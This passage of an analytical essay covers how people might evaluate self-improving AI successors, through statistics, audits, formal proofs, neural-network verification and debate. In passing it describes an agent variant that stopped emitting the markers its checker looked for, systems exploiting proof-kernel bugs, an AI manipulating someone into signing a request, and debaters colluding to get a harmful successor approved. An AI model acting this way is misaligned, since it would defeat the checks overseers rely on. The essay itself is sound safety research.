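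Losses can also add up when each change looks acceptable. Suppose a test can't reliably detect a fall of less than one percentage point, and each of 20 changes lowers the system's reliability by half a point. Comparing each version with the one before it would probably show nothing, although reliability has fallen by ten points in total. The evaluator could detect the fall by comparing the latest version with the first, which takes little extra work if somebody has kept the first version.

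The opposite mistake is to accept useless changes that score well by luck. Chen, Zhu and Zheng consider a loop in which no proposal is better or worse than the original, but the test scores vary at random. The loop keeps any proposal that beats the best score so far. After 99 proposals, it will on average have accepted 4.2, and the best score will be about 2.5 standard deviations above the original's true score. If every version can answer half of all questions correctly and each is tested on 100 new ones, one standard deviation is 5 percentage points, so the system will seem to have improved by about 12.5 points even though its ability has not changed.

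We can use this to check the Darwin Gödel Machine. With a true success rate of 20% and 60 tasks per version, the standard deviation is about 5.2 points, and the luckiest of about 80 versions whose changes had no effect would gain 12 or 13 points. The reported gain on SWE-bench was 30 points, so luck can't explain most of it. The improved agent also did better than the first one when the researchers switched the language model, which is further evidence that the changes were useful.

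The calculation assumes independent errors. If every version is tested on the same questions, their scores tend to rise and fall together, and fewer useless changes are accepted. But a system that keeps working on the same questions can become good at those in particular. Fan and colleagues avoided both issues by measuring the final gain on 490 problems that were not used to choose the edits.

### An audit of self-improvement claims

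Chen, Zhu and Zheng wanted to know how often researchers take precautions like these. In October 2026, they searched for papers whose title or abstract mentioned recursive self-improvement or a close variant, and found 114 that reported relevant experiments. In 90 of these, the researchers described their own system as recursively self-improving.

Researchers separate claims about the final system from claims about the process that produced it. A better score on new tasks shows that the final system is better. To show that the process works reliably, they have to rerun the whole loop, because one good result might be luck. Of 90 studies, 60% tested the final system on tasks that had not been used to select it. Only 22% ran the loop at least two more times and tested the outcomes properly.

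The most important claim is that the system has become better at improving itself, since this is what makes self-improvement recursive. Larger gains in later rounds don't prove it, because later versions may be easier to improve. Suppose any method would add 0.1 points to one version of a system and 0.8 points to the next. Progress will speed up even if the system's method of improvement stays the same.

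To separate the two explanations, researchers can give the old and new methods the same starting system and budget, then compare the results. Chen, Zhu and Zheng call this a swap test. Of the 26 studies that claimed a better method of improvement, 23 reported some related comparison, but only 4 did a swap test. "Darwin Gödel Machine" reports a different comparison, between a run where the part that makes improvements could change and a run where it couldn't. This can show that letting the part change is worthwhile over a whole run, but it doesn't directly compare an early method with a later one, because the two runs reach different systems along the way.

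The audit itself has weaknesses. An AI assistant classified the studies, and a human then independently classified a random sample of 30. A third reader settled the 177 disagreements without knowing which answers were the AI's, and sided with the human in 174 of them. For most of the other studies, nobody reviewed the AI's classifications individually, although the researchers revised their rules and had the AI classify the studies again. In the sample that people had checked, only 45% of the self-described recursive systems had a proper test on new tasks, and only 14% had at least two tested reruns. The main figures may therefore overstate how good the evidence is.

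Researchers also concentrate on tasks that are easy to check. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *System for Recursive Self-Improving Systems Themselves*, surveyed 45 recent systems and found that 69% of them improve against a target that a machine can check, such as a test suite or an answer key. They also counted 55 improvement loops across 22 fields, 53 of them in fields where researchers can check the main test by running a program, running a simulation or reproducing a known result. Eight fields had none. Tan and colleagues are promoting a broader system of their own, so they have a reason to emphasise this gap, but the gap is what we should expect if every loop needs a fast and reliable evaluator.

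This limits what anyone can conclude from the successes. A system that gets better at fixing bugs has passed a test with fairly clear answers. An evaluator may also want to know whether the system respects permission or reports its own mistakes, but nobody has a set of correct answers to check that against. The self-improvement loop will tend to improve whatever the test measures, and may neglect or damage anything else. The best-tested abilities of a successor could therefore be the ones the evaluator is least worried about.

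### Measuring automation inside a company

The systems described so far are research projects. AI companies run a larger and slower version of the loop, in which people and models build the next model together. Chen, Wang and Qu cite Anthropic's report that Claude wrote over 80% of the code the company adopted in May 2026, while people still mostly chose which problems to work on. They treat this as background rather than evidence, and point out that outsiders know only what the companies decide to publish.

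The share of code that a model writes is also a poor measure of how closely people evaluate that code. A person might read every line, which gives them a chance to understand each change, or might check only whether the finished product passes its tests, which mostly measures the effect. Chen, Wang and Qu distinguish these as two degrees of human involvement. A company could move from the first to the second simply because its models write code faster than anyone can read it.

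Anthropic also has an index of how much of its AI research is automated, based on ratings by its own models. This is a practical way to rate a large amount of work, but a new model may rate the same work differently from the old one, so the index could rise even if automation has not. The models might also overrate their own contributions, and a second model from the same family might share the error.

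In the audit of self-improvement studies, the AI assistant agreed with the final human-checked answers on only 81% of items, which is a warning against relying on AI ratings alone. Anthropic could reduce the problem by having people rate a random sample of the work without seeing the models' ratings. It could also have both the old model and its replacement rate the new work. If the old model's ratings rose just as much, the change of rater would be a less likely cause of the increase, though both models could still share a bias that only the human ratings would reveal.

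## Proving properties without understanding the system

Test scores and ratings cover only the cases that somebody tried, but a mathematical proof can cover every case. Formal verification means proving that a system meets a specification, which is an exact statement of a property it must have. If people can rely on such proofs without understanding the system, premise 4 is too strong.

### Proofs that nobody has followed

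A proof assistant is a program that checks proofs written in a formal language. In Lean, a widely used one, a person or an AI system writes the definitions, the statement of a theorem and its proof. A small program called the kernel then checks that each step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. This check doesn't require understanding the idea behind the proof, so a proof with a million steps can be checked the same way as one with ten, though it takes longer.

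On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts produced by an unreleased model. They form 372 groups of related results and came from a test with roughly 4,000 problems, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. About 42% of the main results have a Lean proof, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026).

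Experts have been unable to follow some of the written versions. Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) describes a senior mathematician who tried to read the paper on one of his favourite problems and said he would have put it straight in the bin if he had received it as a journal editor. Others contained mistakes. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day because of a sign error and revised 14 more, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems*.

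If the kernel has accepted a proof, a reader can be confident of the theorem without following the manuscript. *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (2026) describes a project in which people never review a proof. They check only whether the kernel accepted it and whether the statement it proves is the one they intended.

A proof that the kernel can check may take far more work to write than one for people. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* reports that an OpenAI model resolved a geometry problem in 18 pages, but that the Lean version ran to 1.2 million lines, mainly because the argument relied on a deep earlier result that nobody had yet put into Lean. Hardly anyone will read those lines, but nobody needs to, because the kernel checks them.

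### A valid proof beside a different explanation

In September 2026, OpenAI announced a proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, can break down in finite time. It published both a written paper and a Lean proof. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, compared the two and found that they don't match. One lemma in the paper bounds the derivatives of a function using four further derivatives of the input. The closest Lean theorem needs five, so it is weaker. For another estimate, the Lean proof reaches a different bound by a different argument.

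In a simpler example, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen gave GPT-6 Astra a false proof of a true statement, that *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1 is never negative when *x* is at least −1. The proof factorises the expression as (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)², which equals −1 at *x* = 0, where the original expression equals 1. When they asked for the same argument in Lean, Astra returned a valid proof based on the correct factors, (*x* − 1)²(*x* + 1). Lean's kernel accepted this proof, but the original argument was still wrong.

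The mismatch in the Navier–Stokes proof probably doesn't affect the theorem. Anders Hansen thinks the Lean code does contain a solution, and OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026). An evaluator who only wants to know that a successor has some property could accept such a mismatch. If she also wants to know how the successor works, an explanation presented with a certificate could mislead her, because it will look as if Lean had checked the explanation too.

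### What a reader still has to trust

The kernel can't check whether a theorem states what people intended. Suppose a specification for a sorting program requires only that the output be in order. A program that always returns an empty list would satisfy it, so the specification also has to require that the output contain the same numbers as the input. *The Equational Theories Project* (2025), a report on a large collaboration that used Lean, warns that a verified proof of a flawed statement is mathematically meaningless, and that only human review can catch the flaw.

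The definitions matter just as much. In Lean's standard library, any number divided by zero is zero. Someone who defines a system's failure rate as failures divided by trials can therefore prove that the rate is below 1% for a system that has had no trials.

A reader also has to trust the kernel. A release note for Lean (2026) describes a bug, fixed on 28 July, that let a malicious program make the kernel accept a proof of any statement. The usual protection is to run a second kernel that somebody else wrote. The developers of Lean (2026) host several, because a disagreement between two kernels reveals bugs that neither would reveal alone. But *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug 14576* reports that a false disproof of the Collatz conjecture, a famous unsolved problem about whole numbers, used two unrelated bugs to pass both the official kernel and a week-old version of the main alternative.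 A system under strong pressure to get its proofs accepted might find such bugs too, much as one variant of the Darwin Gödel Machine found that it could stop writing the markers its checker looked for.

A proof guarantees only the part of a program it covers. The blog kirancodes.me examines a file-compression library that ten AI agents wrote and proved correct in Lean. A search for security flaws still found two, one in a part of the library that had no specification and the other in the software that runs Lean programs.

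This is still a short list compared with everything inside a large neural network. The kernel can also stay the same while the systems it checks change, so the testing people have already done on it still counts when a new successor appears.

### Rice's theorem

By Rice's theorem, no evaluator can have a program that correctly tells whether any given program has a particular property of behaviour, if some programs have that property and others lack it. Such a program could be used to solve the halting problem, which no program can solve.

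Suppose a program called Tester can always detect whether a program will eventually delete a file. For any program P that doesn't touch files, and any input for it, we can write a new program that runs P on that input and then deletes a file. The new program deletes a file exactly when P eventually stops, so we could use Tester to find out whether P stops. No program can determine this for every P, so Tester can't exist. The same argument works for other properties if we change what the new program does after P stops.

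Brcic and Yampolskiy conclude from results of this kind that nobody can have a 100% guarantee of security. They are right about methods that must work on every program, but a programmer can write a program that contains no instruction for deleting files and can't create one, and then prove in a few lines that it never deletes any. Löb's theorem doesn't prevent this, since it limits what a theory can prove about its own proofs. An evaluator could ask for such a proof with every successor, as George Necula and Peter Lee proposed for ordinary software in the 1990s with "proof-carrying code". The supplier has to find the proof, which is hard, and the user only has to check it.

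Rice's theorem also assumes programs with unlimited memory. A neural network of fixed size that does a fixed amount of computing always stops, and it has a finite number of possible inputs. In principle someone could try them all, but it would take too long.

### A verified operating system kernel

seL4 is the best-known example of software that people wrote in order to verify it. It is a microkernel, the small core of an operating system that controls which programs can use which parts of the memory and processor. (It has nothing to do with Lean's kernel.) Gerwin Klein and colleagues (2009), in *seL4: Formal Verification of an OS Kernel*, proved that its C code does only what its specification allows. This rules out whole classes of common faults, such as writing past the end of a block of memory.

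The seL4 kernel had about 8,700 lines of code, and its proof had about 200,000. Designing and writing the kernel took 2.2 person-years. The proof took about 20, of which 11 were specific to seL4 and the rest went into tools and methods that others could reuse. The team also simplified the design, for example by limiting when one operation could interrupt another. The original proof assumed that the compiler, the hardware and a small amount of assembly code worked correctly, although later work extended it to the compiled program.

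Klein and colleagues had to understand seL4 extremely well to find the proof, but a person who relies on the proof needs to understand only the specification and the assumptions. For premise 4, this means that understanding a system helps someone produce a proof, but that person need not be the evaluator.

After adding interrupts and a fuller system for managing memory, the team spent another one and a half to two person-years repairing the proof. People couldn't repair proofs fast enough for a system that redesigned itself every week, so AI systems would have to write them. Mint reports that OpenAI's model took about 88 hours to produce its Navier–Stokes solution, and that formalising and verifying it took another 17. This suggests that proofs may come to take much less time, at least where someone has already stated exactly what to prove.

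### Verifying neural networks

Verifying a neural network is harder because nobody wrote it with a proof in mind. Researchers usually choose a set of inputs and try to prove that the output stays within certain limits for all of them. For example, they might prove that the network gives one particular photograph the same label as long as no pixel changes by more than a small amount.

Verification tools can't try every input, so they calculate with ranges. Suppose a network takes a number *x* between 0 and 1. One unit outputs *x* + 1, a second outputs *x*, and the network subtracts the second from the first. The answer is always 1, and we want to prove that it is above 0.5. The first unit's output lies between 1 and 2 and the second's between 0 and 1, so the ranges alone show only that the answer lies between 0 and 2, which isn't enough. If we split the inputs into four equal parts and repeat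 the calculation, the answer in each part lies between 0.75 and 1.25, which proves the property.

The number of cases grows exponentially with the number of inputs. Splitting each of five inputs into four parts makes 1,024 cases, but doing the same for the 3,072 numbers in a small colour image makes a number of cases with 1,850 digits. Better tools therefore also track how the units depend on one another. In the example, both units depend on *x* in the same way, and tracking this gives the answer 1 without any splitting.

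Researchers compare these tools in an annual competition. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) lists 13 tools and 24 sets of problems in the main track, up from 16 the year before. A tool earns 10 points for proving a property or finding a counterexample and loses 150 for a wrong answer. α,β-CROWN, which combines splitting with the kind of tracking just described, won first place.

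The most useful properties are about small networks. One set of problems uses networks that advise aircraft on avoiding collisions, each with five inputs and about 13,000 weights. One property to prove is that the network's score for "clear of conflict" stays below a fixed limit when the other aircraft is distant and much slower. The largest network in the competition classifies images and has 138 million weights, but only 18 of the 3,373 problems in the main track involved it. A language model with 70 billion weights is about 500 times larger than that network.

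Specifying what to prove may be harder than coping with a network's size. A proof that a network gives a photograph the same label after small changes doesn't show that the label is right. Proving that it is would require a mathematical definition of which arrangements of pixels show a cat. Correct behavior is easier to specify for the aircraft networks because their inputs are already quantities such as distance and speed.

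Even these proofs are usually about an idealised network. Many tools assume exact arithmetic, but computers round their results, so a borderline case can give different results on different software. Ladner and colleagues dealt with this by fixing the software version and not penalising a counterexample if its output was within 0.0001 of the required value.

Second place went to vibecheck, which its developers built in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant. They call it "vibe-coded", a term for letting an AI write a program without reading the code closely. Anyone can check a counterexample from vibecheck by running the network on it, but when vibecheck reports that a property holds, the competition marks the result wrong only if another tool finds a valid counterexample. An evaluator would want stronger evidence that the property holds, such as a certificate that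 a small, separate program could check.

### Guaranteed safe AI

David Dalrymple and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose extending this kind of assurance to powerful AI systems. Their approach has three parts:

- a world model, which describes mathematically how the system's actions affect the world;
- a safety specification, which states which effects are acceptable;
- a verifier, which produces a proof that the system meets the specification according to the world model, or a proven limit on the probability that it doesn't.

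Imagine an AI that balances an electricity grid. The world model would describe the power lines, the generators and the range of possible demand. The specification might require that no line carries more than its rated load. The verifier would have to show that the AI's decisions keep every line within that limit at every level of demand the model allows. Nobody would have to know how the AI makes its decisions.

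Andrew Dickson objects in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that the proof is about a model of the physical world, and that nobody can model the world well enough for such a proof to guarantee much about reality. He doesn't expect better AI to solve this quickly, because many of the necessary measurements don't exist. Others worry that the method would be too slow and expensive to compete with ordinary AI development.

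Supporters reply that a world model doesn't have to predict exactly what will happen. Engineers don't know tomorrow's wind speed, but they can build a bridge to withstand any wind up to a certain limit. A monitor can also compare the model's predictions with what happens and switch to a simple backup controller if they don't match. AI systems could do much of the writing of the models and proofs.

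These are good answers for an electricity grid. They are less convincing for an assistant that talks to millions of people, since its main effects depend on what those people believe and do next. Nobody has a limit for persuasion equivalent to the maximum wind speed. A model that included everything people might do in response would probably make it impossible to prove that any interesting reply was safe.

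Dalrymple took the idea to the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a government research funder, which set up a £59 million programme called Safeguarded AI. The programme began with separate strands for mathematical tools, machine learning and applications such as energy. ARIA had planned to give a single organisation £18 million for the main machine-learning work, but in late 2025 it dropped that plan and focused more on the mathematical tools. This may be sensible, as general-purpose models have become so good at writing proofs, but it means the programme is still some way from verifying a powerful AI system in use.

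### Specifications when the concepts change

People have to write the specification in concepts they understand, because otherwise they can't judge whether it matches what they mean. If the system redesigns itself and changes how it represents the world, the specification must still refer to the right things.

Some properties are easy to state in a way that means the same for every successor. "The program never sends data to an outside address" is one, because it mentions only what the computer does. But suppose developers find a pattern in a network that represents permission, and prove that the system never deletes files while this pattern is inactive. A successor with a new architecture may have no such pattern, or it may have a similar one that becomes active for anything nobody has explicitly forbidden. In either case, the old proof would not show that the successor never deletes files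 without permission.

Peter de Blanc (2011) called this kind of difficulty an "ontological crisis". A common example is a machine whose makers want it to make as much diamond as possible and have defined diamond as a certain arrangement of carbon atoms. If the machine replaces its theory of atoms with one about protons, neutrons and electrons, nothing in the new theory is labeled "carbon". People can see that an atom with six protons is carbon, but the machine needs a rule that connects the two theories.

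Changing the representation doesn't always break a proof. Klein and colleagues described seL4 in three ways, as an abstract specification, a more detailed design and the C code. They mapped the states of each description to those of the next, then proved that each more detailed description allowed only behavior that the previous one allowed. A successor AI could in principle supply the same kind of mapping to its predecessor. However, the seL4 team could write these mappings because people had written all three descriptions. For two trained networks, someone would first have to find out what their internal states represent.

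Developers could instead define permission outside the AI, for example as a digital signature from an authorised person. That definition would still apply after any redesign of the AI. But a signature is only a substitute for what the developers care about, and the AI could obey the rule while persuading someone to sign a request she didn't understand.

They could also keep the world model fixed and write every specification in its terms. But a successor might act through something the model leaves out. A proof based on the usual rules of digital circuits would have been wrong about Thompson's evolved circuit, because those rules ignore the effects that his unconnected cells had on their neighbours.

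Updating the model is hard. In *Beyond Fixed Representations*, Cao and Yang (2026) point out that an automatic verifier works within a fixed set of concepts and may be unable to measure the value of a new one. They are writing about scientific discovery, but the point also applies to safety. A factory's safety rules in 1890 could limit heat and fumes, but they couldn't mention radioactivity, which nobody discovered until 1896.

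A specification can guard against unknown dangers by permitting only actions that people know to be safe. A factory that used only approved materials would have avoided radium without having heard of it, but it would also have missed every useful new material. People who build a successor smarter than themselves usually want it to come up with things beyond what they already know to be safe.

### Turning explanations into proofs

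Interpretability could help connect a network's internal states to human concepts. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Jason Gross and colleagues (2024) tried to turn explanations of small networks into proofs about the networks' performance.

Researchers trained 151 small transformers to pick the largest number in a short list. With four numbers from 0 to 63, there are 16,777,216 possible lists. Running a network on all of them proves exactly how accurate it is, even if no one understands how it works. But the researchers knew roughly that each network gives most of its attention to the largest number and copies it to the output. They could therefore group many lists together and check only the list in each group where the smaller numbers would interfere most.

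Gross and colleagues compared 102 ways of constructing such a proof. Shorter proofs required more understanding of the network, and more accurate explanations gave better guarantees. But the shorter proofs tended to guarantee a lower accuracy than the network had. The explanations were only approximately right, and a proof has to assume that all the small differences between the explanation and the network add up in the worst possible way. A larger network would have many more of these differences.

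Wilson Wu and colleagues (2024) used the same approach on networks that had learned to combine rearrangements of five objects. Their explanation led to a proof that was three times faster than trying every case and guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks. Explanations from earlier studies gave no useful guarantee. Chun Hei Yip and colleagues (2024) returned to modular addition and worked out a compact explanation of the middle layer in networks that use the Pizza method.

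Proofs of this kind are a strict test of an explanation. A researcher who mistook a Pizza network for a Clock would have trouble proving a good guarantee from the Clock formula.

This work also supports a weaker version of premise 4. An evaluator who can try every case needs no explanation, but she can do this only for tiny systems. A language model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens has 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ possible prompts of 1,000 tokens. A proof about a system that large requires finding a pattern in how the network works that makes the proof short enough. Another AI system could find the pattern, and people might be unable to follow its explanation. If it could turn that explanation into a proof, the evaluator would still have to understand only the statement being proved.

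### Debate and interactive proofs

A weaker judge can sometimes check a stronger system by asking it questions, a method called an interactive proof, even when nobody can write out a complete proof. For example, a machine might claim to distinguish two vapours that smell the same to people. The judge secretly flips a coin to choose one, lets the machine sample it, and asks which it was. If she repeats this 20 times, a machine that is only guessing has about one chance in a million of being right every time. If the machine is always right, she can be almost certain that it detects a real difference, although she doesn't know what the difference is.

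In *AI safety via debate*, Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei (2018) proposed that two AI systems argue for opposite answers while a person judges. Suppose the systems disagree about the result of a calculation with a million steps. The judge asks each for the value at the halfway point. If their values differ, the first mistake is in the first half. Otherwise it is in the second half. She then repeats the question on the half that contains the mistake, and after 20 questions only one step is left. She can check that step herself, so the honest system wins without her having to follow the whole calculation.

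This works because the honest system knows the correct value at every step. In other arguments, it may know that a conclusion is wrong without being able to find the mistake. A dishonest system could present 100 plausible steps containing an error that neither system can locate.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras, 2025) offers a partial solution. One system, the prover, divides its claim into smaller claims. The other, the estimator, only has to give each smaller claim a probability, without finding the mistake. The prover then chooses a smaller claim whose probability it disputes, and the debate continues with that claim. The paper proves that an honest debater can win with about as much computing power as its opponent.

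The theorem requires the arguments to be stable, meaning that small changes in the probabilities don't alter the conclusion. An argument that holds only if 100 independent steps are all right isn't stable, because raising each step's probability from 99% to 99.9% raises the whole argument's probability from 37% to 90%. It is unclear how many of the questions that matter to an evaluator have stable arguments.

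The judge also has to get the last, simplest questions right. If she has a consistent blind spot, a dishonest debater can steer the argument towards it. The theorem also assumes that both debaters are trying to win. If both preferred to have a harmful successor approved, neither would point out the other's mistakes, and the judge might never see the step she needed to check.
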